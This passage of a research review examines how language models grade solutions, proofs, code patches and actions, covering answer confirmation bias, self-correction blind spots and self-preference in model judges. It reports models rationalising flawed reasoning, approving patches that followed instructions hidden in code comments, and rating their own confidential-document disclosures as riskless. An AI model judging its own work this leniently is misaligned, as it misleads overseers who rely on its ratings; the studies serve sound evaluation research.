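| Grade flawed reasoning with a right answer | 25.2% to 83.4% | 74.5% |

On the main test, o1, the oldest OpenAI model in the group, graded 25.2% of the solutions correctly, GPT 5 graded 51.6%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded 79%. Claude Fable 5 did best, with 83.4%, but gave full marks to one in six flawed solutions.

Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore caught more flaws than the people did. But people's scores dropped only 6.3 points from solving to grading, while Claude Fable 5's dropped at least 11 and GPT 5's at least 43. People also spent less time grading than solving, while the models wrote more when grading flawed solutions than when solving problems.

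The human comparison has two weaknesses. The participants saw only school-level problems, while the models' scores include competition problems, which the models graded less well. The participants were also stricter. They marked down 17% of the sound solutions, while no model marked down more than 9.5%, and a grader who marks down more of everything will catch more flaws.

In one example, Henry rides 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far he rode between the stops. A full solution subtracts 20 from 60 to get 40, then 15 from 40 to get 25. The damaged solution goes from 40 to 25 without mentioning the 15 miles, which is the omission the models were asked to notice. DeepSeek-R1 noticed it, but reasoned that the student must have used the 15 miles "internally", called the omission minor and gave full marks. Sun and colleagues call this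 forced rationalisation, where an evaluator notices something odd and invents a reason to accept it. They distinguish it from blind endorsement, where the evaluator misses the flaw.

Some teachers might have been just as generous to Henry's solution. The human graders were close to chance on missing steps, and all nine models also did poorly on them. The models mostly caught circular reasoning, but many did poorly on shuffled steps. GPT-5.4 gave one shuffled solution full marks while describing its order as "not ideal", although the instructions included a shuffled solution that deserved only 1 point. Part of the measured gap therefore comes from lenient scoring of flaws that a model detected, rather than a failure to detect them.

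Graders can disagree even about a circular argument. In another problem, Jeff has 60 toy vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The damaged solution appeals to a made-up "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and declares that there are 20 trucks, and that doubling this number to get the number of cars completes the set of 60. GPT 6 Astra gave it full marks on the grounds that this amounts to the equation t + 2t = 60. Sun and colleagues object that the student never wrote that equation, though the sentence about doubling comes close to stating it.

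### Evidence that the answer sways the verdict

Sun and colleagues attribute much of the failure to what they call answer confirmation bias. When a model can easily reach the right answer and the solution contains that answer, the model is more likely to accept the reasoning.

They looked for this in the evaluators' chains of thought, or in summaries where developers do not release the full text. Claude Haiku 5.5 sorted each one by whether the evaluator solved the problem first or checked the solution step by step. In a substantial share of cases, the evaluator solved the problem first and then confirmed the answer. The excuses for odd steps largely disappeared when the final answer was wrong. These labels are rough, since human annotators agreed with Haiku in 73 of 100 cases and chance would give about half. Haiku classed both Henry's and Jeff's cases as step-by-step checking, so a model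 can excuse bad reasoning without solving the problem first.

A written chain of thought may not reflect how a model reaches its verdict, so Sun and colleagues also examined four open-weight models, whose internal workings outsiders can inspect. As a model reads, each layer computes long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to predict from these activations, in this case, whether the reasoning is sound.

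Sun and colleagues trained a probe on cases the model had judged correctly, namely sound solutions it accepted and flawed ones it rejected. The probe for GPT-oss-20B was about 89% accurate on new cases of these kinds, but did worse than chance on flawed solutions the model had accepted. Other probes estimated the probability that a solution's reasoning was sound at different points in the model's chain of thought. For flawed solutions the model accepted, this estimate began near 50% and rose above 80% just before the verdict.

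In the training cases, however, the model's verdict always matched whether the reasoning was sound, so the probe may have learned to predict the verdict instead. Such a probe would fail wherever the verdict is wrong. Sun and colleagues therefore trained another probe on data that also included flawed solutions the model had accepted. In GPT-oss-20B, the new probe still did little better than chance on such solutions, which they take as a sign that a correct answer corrupts the model's internal representation of the reasoning.

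Their breakdown by type of flaw is hard to reconcile with this. GPT-oss-20B caught only 23% of the shuffled solutions, while a probe on its activations caught 84%, so the model seems to have contained information about the flaw that did not affect its verdict. When premises were missing, the probe did no better than the model, which suggests that the model did not represent the flaw internally at all.

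Probes show only what information is present, so Sun and colleagues used a technique called patching to test whether the answer affects the verdict. They took flawed solutions that a model had accepted, added 1 to the final answer and recorded the activations that the new answer produced. They ran the model on the original text but substituted the recorded activations at the position of the answer. When they did this at every layer, between 52% and 86% of the verdicts flipped to "incorrect", depending on the model. Changing the number in the text itself had a similar effect.

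Many of these "correct" verdicts therefore depended on the solution having the right answer. This doesn't show that the models would have found the flaw without the right answer, because a wrong answer is itself a good reason to reject a solution. GPT-oss-20B rejected one patched algebra solution because a coefficient was 22 instead of 21. In another patched case, where the answer had changed from 9 to 10, it called the answer correct and accepted the same empty argument as before.

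Models built to check individual steps also have this weakness. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, and developers use the scores to train or guide other models. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, one of those Sun and colleagues tested, caught 94% of flawed solutions with wrong answers but only 68% of those with right answers. One possible cause is how developers label the training data. They often have a model continue from a step many times and count how often it reaches the right answer. A strong model can recover from a flawed step and still reach the right answer, so the flawed step may get a good score. Sun and colleagues suspect that reasoning models have the weakness because their training rewards right final answers, but they did not test this.

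### Judging proofs

A proof problem gives the conclusion in advance, so only the argument can be judged. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on both writing and judging university-level proofs. For the judging task, experts with doctoral-level training marked 888 model-written proofs as valid or invalid and located the errors.

GPT-5.5 accepted 79% of the valid proofs and rejected 73% of the invalid ones. Its explanation agreed with the experts' for only 55% of the invalid proofs, so it rejected some of them for the wrong reasons. Claude Opus 4.8 was more lenient, accepting 96% of the valid proofs but rejecting only 38% of the invalid ones. These proofs were harder to judge than most, because Kong and colleagues had selected ones on which an automatic checker's verdicts varied from run to run.

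Polished writing seems to be one reason model graders overrate weak proofs. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), a model grading without a reference solution overscored weak proofs by an average of 1.7 points on a seven-point scale. In 16 of the 20 largest disagreements with human grades, the proof was well presented but contained basic logical errors.

Graders may also go wrong by giving credit piece by piece. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes a proof that applied a valid theorem to a wrongly defined object, which made the rest of the proof meaningless. Ordinary model graders still added up marks for the separate parts. A justification for a high grade had to assume that the student had "implicitly" corrected the definition, which the proof does not support. DeepSeek-R1 excused Henry's missing subtraction in much the same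 way.

### Why the results differ

The findings conflict only if judging is a single skill. An evaluator can check a final answer by solving the problem and comparing results, a method as reliable as its ability to solve the problem. An evaluator shown an odd reply can see the odd word or claim and does not have to overcome a habit of producing it. An evaluator auditing an argument must compare each step with what came before, and if it already knows the answer, it may fill in gaps in the argument.

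The number of acceptable answers also affects these comparisons. In *GuessBench* (2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 80% of its attempts to build something in the game Minecraft, but identified only 40% of the things that players had built. Many different builds would pass as a castle, but a guess at what somebody built has to match one answer, which partly explains the 40-point difference.

Kong and colleagues compared the two skills within one subject by ranking models on how well they wrote proofs and how well they judged them, using 31 problems that appeared in both tests. The correlation between the rankings was only 0.21, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Better provers rejected more invalid proofs, with a correlation of 0.78, but they also tended to reject more valid ones, so some of their success at catching errors may come from strictness.

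Training can also improve a model's skill at judging separately from its skill at producing answers. Kong and colleagues started with Intern-S2-Preview-35B, which had proved 27% of the undergraduate problems, while GPT-5.5 had proved 64.5%. They trained it on about 2,000 expert assessments and 1,200 repaired proofs, rewarding it for agreeing with the experts' reasons as well as their verdicts. On 94 proofs kept out of training, the trained model scored 79 and GPT-5.5 scored 71 on a measure that combines accuracy on valid and invalid proofs. The trained model's score rose to 82 when it accepted a proof only if the proof passed all eight separate checks.

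## Experiments that change only who seems to have written the text

A model may judge its own answer more favourably than somebody else's for reasons other than authorship. The answer may be better, its style may be one that the model tends to score highly, or it may contain a mistake that the model makes again when judging. Comparisons between different texts can't easily separate these explanations from an effect of authorship. Experimenters can separate them by showing a model the same text twice and changing only its apparent source, which keeps quality, style and errors the same. If the verdicts still differ after enough trials to average out the noise, the difference must come from how the text was presented.

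The simplest way to change the apparent author is to name one, for example by telling the model that a text is its own. Experimenters can also move the text from a turn marked as the user's to a turn marked as the model's. This also changes the model's task, because a model continues its own turn but replies to a user's.

### One error in two places

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted errors in conversations and recorded whether models still reached the right final answer. The same error appeared either at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued, or in the user's message. In the simplest example, the question is 1 + 1 and the planted answer is 3. The model ended its turn without adding anything when the 3 was in its own reply, but answered 2 when the 3 was in the user's message.

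The errors came from three sets of problems. The first has 286 trivial questions like this one. The second has 1,313 school maths problems, with a mistake that GPT-4.1 inserted into each solution. The third has 448 harder maths problems, with mistakes that a language model made while solving them.

Tsui expresses the difference between the two versions as a ratio, called the self-correction blind spot:

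blind spot = 1 − (A_model / A_user)

A_model is the share of problems the model gets right when the error is in its own turn, and A_user is the share it gets right when the error is in the user's message. On the school problems, Claude Sonnet 4 had an A_model of 0.655 and an A_user of 0.974, so its blind spot is 1 − 0.655/0.974, or about 33%.

The blind spot is a ratio, so it can make a small difference look large. Llama-3.1-8B solved 18.1% of the harder problems when the error was in the user's message and 2% when the error was in its own turn, which is a gap of 16 percentage points but a blind spot of 89%. On the trivial questions, Claude Sonnet 4 had a larger gap of 57 points but a smaller blind spot of 57%.

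Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. The models could correct many errors they left alone in their own turns, so lack of knowledge can't explain those failures. But the models differed widely. Llama 4 Scout recovered from 98% of the trivial errors in its own turn, while Mistral Small recovered from 4%. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) also reports that models often recover from a planted mistake within a single response, although they commonly miss simple ones.

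The blind spot measures more than authorship. In the 1 + 1 example, the model's turn already contains a complete answer and nobody has asked for a check, whereas a user who sends a question with a wrong answer invites a comment on it. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate role from position in the conversation, and limits the conclusion to "conversational role rather than authorship".

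*Pushback in a Haystack* reports that models object less to a false statement when the user attributes it to a textbook rather than a friend. The user's turn is therefore not a neutral standard, and the size of a blind spot could depend on how the user's message introduces the error.

### Three ways to shrink the blind spot

Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. Every problem in the benchmark contains an error, so the result doesn't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

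Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some did better when the error was in their own turn. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, for example, solved 91.6% of the school problems with the error in its own turn and 88.9% with the error in the user's message. Qwen3-14B allows a closer comparison because users can switch its reasoning on or off. Averaged over the three sets, it recovered from 12% of the errors in its own turn with reasoning off, 84% with reasoning on, and 87% with reasoning off and "Wait" added.

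Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In five common training collections for chat models, at least half of the examples contained no word such as "Wait", "But" or "Hmm" that might signal a correction. In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two. Its blind spot fell by 76.0%, even though over 98% of the examples had nothing to do with maths.

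Part of that fall came from a loss of skill. After training, the model's accuracy on errors in the user's message dropped from 79.7% to 67.8% on the trivial questions and from 65.2% to 55.6% on the school problems, and a lower A_user makes the blind spot smaller. But most of the fall came from a real improvement. The model's accuracy on errors in its own turn rose from 13.6% to 61.9% on the trivial questions and from 1.9% to 36.3% on the school problems.

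Tsui also altered the activations of two small models. A model's activations at the end of an error differ depending on whether the error is in the model's turn or the user's. Tsui averaged this difference over many problems and called the result a conversational-role direction. Subtracting a multiple of this direction while a model processes an error in its own turn moves the activations towards those that a user's error would produce. The table shows accuracy on the school problems at the strongest setting. As a control, Tsui subtracted a random direction of the same size.

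| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Error in the model's turn | 1.9% | 19.0% |
| Same, minus a random direction | 2.8% | 19.2% |
| Same, minus the role direction | 31.4% | 60.8% |
| Error in the user's message | 65.2% | 89.5% |

The input text is the same in the first three rows, so the improvement must come from the change to the activations. This change closes about half of the gap in each model. A direction computed on the school problems also helped on the harder ones, which suggests that it isn't specific to one kind of error. As a side effect of the strongest setting, Llama sometimes printed the marker that opens an assistant turn before correcting the error, as though its own text were a message to answer. "Wait" hardly moved the activations along this direction, so it seems to work through a different mechanism.

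### Errors that the models made themselves

The figures so far come from errors that someone else put into the conversation. Such errors may be unusually easy to spot, as *Single-Utterance Self-Correction* warns about its planted mistakes. A model's own mistakes are more likely to involve things it finds hard.

Tsui tested this with mistakes that three small models had made on maths and factual questions and had not corrected. When the mistakes were in the user's message, the models got only 4.3% to 10.8% of the questions right. The blind-spot formula is uninformative here because the test includes only uncorrected mistakes, so A_model is zero by design and the blind spot would be 100% for any positive A_user.

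These models could therefore have corrected at least 4.3% to 10.8% of the mistakes, although some successes may come from having a second attempt. In the other cases, the model may have lacked the knowledge or failed to use it. Moving a mistake to the user's message usually made no difference for these small models, so the 64.5% average does not mean that models would catch most of their own mistakes if those mistakes came from a user.

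### Correcting an error without mentioning it

*The Self-Correction Illusion* keeps both the error and the request constant. A wrong claim always appears in the model's own reasoning, and the prompt always ends with the same instruction to audit that reasoning. Some versions also copy the claim into a user message, a tool's output or a system message labelled as memory. A separate judge model then decides whether the reply explicitly identifies the claim as wrong.

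At least one of these copies produced a significant increase in 10 of 12 combinations of model and subject, and the largest increases ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. Qwen2.5-72B flagged 17% of the wrong maths claims without a copy and 70% when the copy had the memory label. Repetition explains little of this, because a second copy inside the model's own reasoning added only about 7 points. Setting the claim apart with brackets or a neutral tag raised the rate to 33–40%, so part of the effect came from making the claim stand out.

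The copies made little difference to the final answers. Models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the wrong claim, so a model that doesn't report an error may still have recovered from it. The experiment used only 30 problems per combination, all cases where the model had earlier failed to flag the error, so the increases don't show how much relabelling would help in ordinary use.

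Another test in the same paper removes the original claim from the comparison and plants a wrong claim in only one place, using problems that the model had solved correctly. Qwen2.5-72B adopted the wrong claim as its final answer about 83% of the time when it was in the model's own reasoning, and at most 3.3% of the time when it was in a message from elsewhere. The claim's position can therefore affect the answer as well as the report, as Tsui found. A single sentence telling the model to treat its memory as true and not verify it was enough to raise the 3.3% rate to 70%.

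### Ratings of code and actions

Developers often ask a model to rate its work, for example to decide whether a program should accept a change or an agent should carry out an action. Khullar and colleagues studied this use with ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They compared three ways of presenting the same work:

- **Fresh context:** a user presents the work in a new conversation and asks for a rating.
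- **Same turn:** the model produces the work and rates it in a single reply.
- **Previous turn:** the work stands in an earlier turn marked as the model's, and the user then asks for a rating.

In one task, models wrote patches (changes to a program) for real software problems and rated how likely the patches were to be correct. The software's own tests showed which patches worked. In another task, Khullar and colleagues hid requests for insecure changes in code comments written as if by the software's maintainers. They kept the patches in which a model had followed these requests, and asked for a risk rating and a decision on whether to accept each patch. Other tasks involved actions on a computer, such as handling suspicious emails or forwarding confidential documents.

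Khullar and colleagues use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well ratings separate working patches from failing ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means that every working patch outranks every failing one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Adding two points to every rating would leave AUROC unchanged, so a fall in AUROC means that the ranking has got worse.

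AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.89 in the same turn and 0.92 after a previous turn. Out of 100 random pairs of a working and a failing patch, the ratings would misorder about 1 in a fresh context, 11 in the same turn and 8 after a previous turn. Ratings of failing patches rose more than ratings of working ones, so the two groups' ratings moved closer together.

The paper is inconsistent about which model produced these numbers. According to its description of the graph, GPT-5 rated its own code and Claude Sonnet 4 was the outside rater, but a later passage presents the same 0.89 and 0.92 as results for Claude Sonnet 4. The paper also gives 0.99 as the score both for a model rating its own code in a fresh context and for a model rating another model's code in a turn marked as the rater's own. Both comparisons support the same conclusion, but the numbers are for one evaluator on one task,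 not an average over ten models.

Some differences in other tasks were much larger. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch that followed a hidden instruction when the patch was presented as its own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context but 0 when the disclosure was presented as its own action. Such reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

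The comparison is less clean for computer actions than for code, because the model rates an action it might take in a fresh context, but one it has apparently already taken in the other formats. People, too, might rate a proposal differently from a completed act. Khullar and colleagues also left out cases in which a model denied having taken the harmful action or replaced it with a safer one, and it may have judged the action most severely in those cases.

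### Why tests on other models' work can miss the bias

The shift was usually largest when the model rating the work had also produced it. Khullar and colleagues call this on-policy judging. In off-policy judging, another model or a person produced the work, even if the conversation presents it as the rating model's own. On the software problems, off-policy AUROC stayed at 0.99 in both self-attributed formats.

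This contrast rules out some simple explanations. If the only cause were harsher wording of the question in a fresh context, ratings of another model's code should have shifted by a similar amount. A tendency to repeat one's own mistakes doesn't fully explain the result either, because the same model ranked these patches almost perfectly in a fresh context. Khullar and colleagues suggest that models recognise their own work in some way, but the contrast does not show how.

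The pattern has exceptions. Ratings of computer actions shifted noticeably even when the model had not generated the actions. On essays written by others, the average shift ranged from 0.74 points higher for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 2.42 points lower for Gemma 3 27B. Seven of the ten models rated the essays lower when they appeared in the model's own turn, as if it had written them.

Developers often test an evaluator on a fixed set of examples from other sources. On the software problems, the evaluator would have looked almost perfect in every format on such a test, and developers would have missed the fall to 0.89. Khullar and colleagues therefore advise developers to move the work into a new context for rating, or at least to test the evaluator on its own output.

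### Labels on work that has no writing style

Khullar and colleagues also told models, in a fresh context, that they had written an insecure patch, that another model had written it, or nothing about who wrote it. Each model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on a scale from 0 to 10. Placing the patch in the model's own turn shifted the ratings much more.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about labels. To remove writing style from the comparison, they had models choose story constraints instead of writing text. Each of ten models received 200 one-sentence constraints describing events, characters, settings and styles, and picked the 20 it considered most useful for a single story. Each model did this 30 times, for a total of 300 selections.

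The constraints were worded the same way for every model, so no selection carried a model's style. The choices still differed enough for a simple classifier to identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The same ten models then scored the selections from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence, how closely the parts depended on one another, and whether the story was worth telling.

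In the first experiment, the judges saw no labels. Seven of the ten gave their own selections a higher average score than those of others. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but almost every other judge also scored its selections highly, so they may simply have been better. To allow for this, Chae and colleagues fitted the model

score = β₀ + β_S × self + judge + selector + selection

Here "self" is 1 when a judge scores its own selection and 0 otherwise. The last three terms account for strict or generous judges, better or worse selectors, and differences between individual selections. β_S is the advantage a judge gives its own work after these adjustments.

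With all ten judges, β_S was 0.18 points. Two judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, gave nearly every selection one of two adjacent scores. Without them, β_S was 0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.06. Self-preference therefore disappears partly because these two were excluded. When Chae and colleagues kept all ten and let the effect differ between judges, the average was still 0.18, but the interval ran from −0.08 to 0.44. They therefore found no reliable preference across judges, but individual judges could still favour or penalise their own work.

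In their second experiment, Chae and colleagues paired one of a judge's own selections with one of another model's that the judge had scored almost equally in the first experiment. They then showed the judge each selection with the label "your own selection" and, separately, with a label attributing it to "another language model", so half of the labels were false. Across 4,800 ratings, the "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points on average, and the true source made no significant difference. The label's effect was 0.57 points for how closely the parts depended on one another, 0.53 for originality, 0.32 for whether the story was worth telling and 0.29 for coherence.

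Comparing these scores with the earlier unlabelled ones shows which label caused the shift:

| Judge | Change with "your own" | Change with "another language model" |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.13 | −0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.18 | −0.44 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.08 | −0.27 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.13 | −0.20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 |
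| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |

All ten judges scored text higher when it was labelled "your own" than when it was labelled "another language model". Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for work labelled as its own and barely changed them for work labelled as another model's, while GPT-5.5 barely changed its scores for the first and lowered them for the second. Averaged over the ten, the "own" label raised scores by about 0.15 points and the "other" label lowered them by about 0.28, so most of the gap came from the "other" label.

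### Whether a stated author has a weak or a strong effect

The two papers differ more in how they describe the effect than in the size they report, and their descriptions are compatible. A gap of 0.43 on a scale from 1 to 7 is about 7% of the six-point range, and half a point on a scale from 0 to 10 is 5%. Khullar and colleagues call the effect weak because they compare it with the much larger shifts they found when the work appeared in the model's own turn. Chae and colleagues call it significant because, with thousands of ratings, it is clearly distinguishable from zero.

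The measured effect also depends on the comparison. In the story experiment, comparing the "own" label with no label would have shown only about a third of the gap. The kind of work being judged matters too. Story constraints have no correct score, so a label has more room to change the verdict than it does with an insecure patch, which contains a flaw that a judge can identify. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test on research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by only 0.2 points on a scale from 1 to 10 and slightly lowered the feasibility score.

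Averages can also hide larger shifts in individual cases. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, asked three current models to score the writing in four human-written documents and changed only the filename, for example from "Document" to "Document_from_Claude". On average, naming the judge's own family rather than a rival's changed the score by 0.1 points or less on a 0–10 scale, and the direction varied between judges. But Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored a sample exam answer 0.75 points higher when the filename named Claude than when it named a rival, and a book extract 0.56 points lower. A filename is a weaker cue than "your own selection", because the judge has to connect the name with itself.

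A model is also more likely to keep an answer when it is shown that answer as its own. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) had Gemma 3 12B choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then gave it advice from an invented second model and asked for a final choice. Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when its first answer was visible and in 32.5% when "xx" replaced it. In trials where the second model's advice was blank, Gemma never changed a visible answer but sometimes changed a hidden one.

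Gemma did more than copy the visible answer. In an easier test, Kumaran and colleagues replaced Gemma's right answer with a wrong one, and Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time. But the main experiment hides the answer rather than changing its author, so it doesn't show whether Gemma would have kept another model's answer as readily.

### Whether more reasoning removes the bias

Reasoning nearly eliminated the blind spot in Tsui's experiments, but Khullar and colleagues report that it does not reduce self-attribution bias. They found no consistent change in the bias when they varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before rating the risk of code. This test covers one model and one task, and it varies the amount of reasoning in a model that already reasons, while Tsui mostly compares models with and without reasoning. Both results could be true of the same model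 if a little reasoning removes most of the blind spot and more reasoning has no further effect.

The tasks also differ. A model that continues past a planted arithmetic error can redo the sum and get a result that contradicts the old one, but it has no such test for a security rating. If it reasons more, it may find another risk, but it may also find another reason why the risk is acceptable, much as some reasoning models in the previous section noticed a gap in a proof and then excused it.

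This explanation fits most but not all of the evidence. Whether a patch passes its tests is a matter of fact, yet if the description of the graph is right, GPT-5, a reasoning model, ranked its patches less accurately when they were presented as its own. But it could not run the tests, so it had no check as decisive as redoing a sum. Even on simple problems, reasoning doesn't always remove the gap. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B had a blind spot of 49% on the trivial questions, and in *The Self-Correction Illusion* the reasoning model Qwen3-30B flagged 30 percentage points more wrong maths claims when a copy had the memory label.

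Labels can influence reasoning models too. Chae and colleagues set their judges to a high reasoning effort wherever the model allowed it, and all ten still scored text labelled "your own" above text labelled "another language model". They did not test a lower setting, so the label effect might have been larger with less reasoning. Varying one model's reasoning budget on both arithmetic errors and risk ratings would show whether the difference comes from the task or from the way the two studies tested reasoning.

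## Studies of judges scoring their own work against other models' work

A judge that prefers its own answers to another model's 70% of the time may be biased, or its answers may be better that often.

Suppose two models answer 100 questions, and exactly one of them is right each time. The stronger model is right on 70 and then judges every pair, with no labels to say who wrote what. It could pick its own answer 70 times in very different ways (the numbers are invented):

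| | An accurate judge picks its own | An error-prone judge picks its own |
|---|---:|---:|
| Own answer right (70 pairs) | 70 | 55 |
| Other answer right (30 pairs) | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 70 | 70 |

Every pick by the accurate judge is justified. The error-prone judge picks its own answer in half of the pairs where that answer is wrong. This still doesn't prove that it favours itself, because it may find those questions hard and do little better than guess, whoever wrote the answers. When researchers corrected for the quality of the answers and then for the difficulty of the questions, much of the apparent bias disappeared.

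### Recognition and familiarity

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested whether models prefer their own texts because they recognise them. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised 2,000 news articles. Each model then compared one of its own summaries with one by a person or another model, judging in separate prompts which was better and which it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summary with 73.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

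The models also tended to prefer their own summaries. The study had no human ratings to show which summaries were better, but some of the preference had to be unjustified. If GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's 70% of the time and GPT-3.5 prefers its own 50% of the time, the shares add up to more than 100%. In some pairs, then, both models prefer their own summary, and they can't both be right. Panickssery and colleagues found shares in their data that added up to more than 100%.

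To test whether self-preference is linked to self-recognition, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, training them further on a small set of examples. After training on 500 articles, both models recognised their own summaries more than 90% of the time, and their self-preference rose roughly in line with their recognition. Models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as choosing the summary with more vowels, showed the same relationship between recognition and self-preference. Better writing doesn't explain the rise in self-preference, because judges did not generally prefer the fine-tuned models' summaries to those of the original models.

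Panickssery and colleagues present this as evidence, but not proof, that recognition causes self-preference. Fine-tuning also made the models more confident in their choices between two texts, which could have raised both scores.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges favour familiar text, whoever wrote it. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model finds each successive token easy to predict. For a text of N tokens,

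perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | earlier tokens))

Perplexity is 2 if a model gives every token a probability of 0.5, and 10 if it gives every token 0.1. A model's own output usually has low perplexity, because software chose the tokens using that model's probabilities.

Wataoka and colleagues used a public collection of conversations in which people had picked the better of two responses. GPT-4 agreed with people in 94% of cases where they preferred its response, but in only 42% of cases where they preferred the other one. The difference, 0.52, was the largest bias score among eight models.

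This score overstates GPT-4's bias toward its own responses. People preferred GPT-4's response in 88% of the 2,238 cases, and GPT-4 preferred it in 90%. GPT-4 chose its own response 160 times when people preferred the other one, and rejected its own 108 times when people preferred it. The 160 errors have a large effect on the score because people preferred the other response so rarely.

Most of the judges rated low-perplexity responses more highly than people did. For four of the six models tested, the judge's preference at a given perplexity was about the same whether or not it had written the response. This supports the explanation that judges favor text that is familiar to them, rather than text they recognize as their own. However, Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4, the model with the largest bias score.

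### Corrections for quality

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used maths, multiple-choice and programming questions with checkable answers. Eleven judges each compared their own answers with those of the same seven models. Chen and colleagues then looked at pairs with exactly one right answer, as in the invented example, and separated legitimate picks from harmful ones.

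When Qwen2.5-72B picked its own maths answer in these pairs, that answer was right 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still picked its own 86% of the time. These figures can both be true because a strong model is seldom wrong when the other model is right. For example, a judge might have the right answer in 96 of 100 pairs and the wrong one in the other four. If it picks its own answer in all 96 and in three of the four, 96 of those 99 picks (97%) are right, but it has still chosen its own answer in 75% of the pairs where it was wrong.

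Because summaries and advice have no answer key, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge's verdicts on them with those of "gold judges", models that wrote neither answer. If a judge picks its own answers 70% of the time and the gold judges pick them 62% of the time, the bias is 8 percentage points. But a judge that evaluates answers better than the gold judges do could look biased, and the gold judges may share errors with the models they assess.

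### The correction for hard questions

These corrections establish which answer is better, but not how hard the judge finds the question. A judge sees its own wrong answers only on questions it got wrong. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that its verdicts on such questions may be unreliable whoever wrote the answers.

Their correction, the evaluator quality baseline, replaces the judge's answer with another model's. They take a question on which the judge's answer lost to a better one and record the probability that the judge votes for its losing answer. They then find a third model whose answer also lost to the same better one, and have the judge compare those two. The judge wrote neither answer in this second comparison, so it has no answer of its own to favour. The measure of self-preference is

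excess = P(vote for own losing answer) − P(vote for another model's losing answer)

The error-prone judge in the invented example picks its own losing answers half the time. If it also picks other models' losing answers 45% of the time, only the difference of 5 percentage points could be self-preference.

Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies with this baseline. The table shows average voting probabilities for five of the results.

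| Judge | Task | Own losing answer | Another model's losing answer | Excess, in points |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-70B | Maths | 28.3% | 30.4% | −2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Maths | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | General knowledge | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Open-ended instructions | 39.1% | 32.3% | 6.8 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

About half of the results lost statistical significance. The reduction averaged 89.6%, which Roytburg and colleagues attribute to the judges' uncertainty on hard questions.

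The reductions behind that average vary widely. Some exceed 100%, which happens when a judge votes for other models' losing answers more often than for its own, and these offset cases where much of the bias remains. Llama-3.3-70B's excess on general knowledge is over a third of its original score, and the larger Qwen models also have a clear excess on several tasks. Some of these results are based on few questions, including only 20 for Qwen2.5-72B on maths.

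The GPT-4 result is directly relevant to the 2024 findings because both come from the same summarisation task. GPT-4 chose its own losing summaries about half the time, but chose other models' losing summaries more often. GPT-5 decided which summaries had lost, so the result depends on the preferences of another OpenAI model.

An excess might also arise because a judge believes its own wrong answer and would choose it no matter which model wrote it. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only third-model answers that contained the same mistake as the judge's answer. The results were similar but less precise.

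### What remains in newer studies

Detailed grading criteria might seem to leave little room for bias. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied rubrics, which are lists of specific criteria that an answer either meets or fails. They began with criteria that software can check, such as whether a reply avoids commas or a program passes a particular test. Looking only at criteria that an answer had failed, they calculated how often each of 12 judges mistakenly passed it:

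ratio = rate for the judge's own answers / average rate for unrelated models' answers

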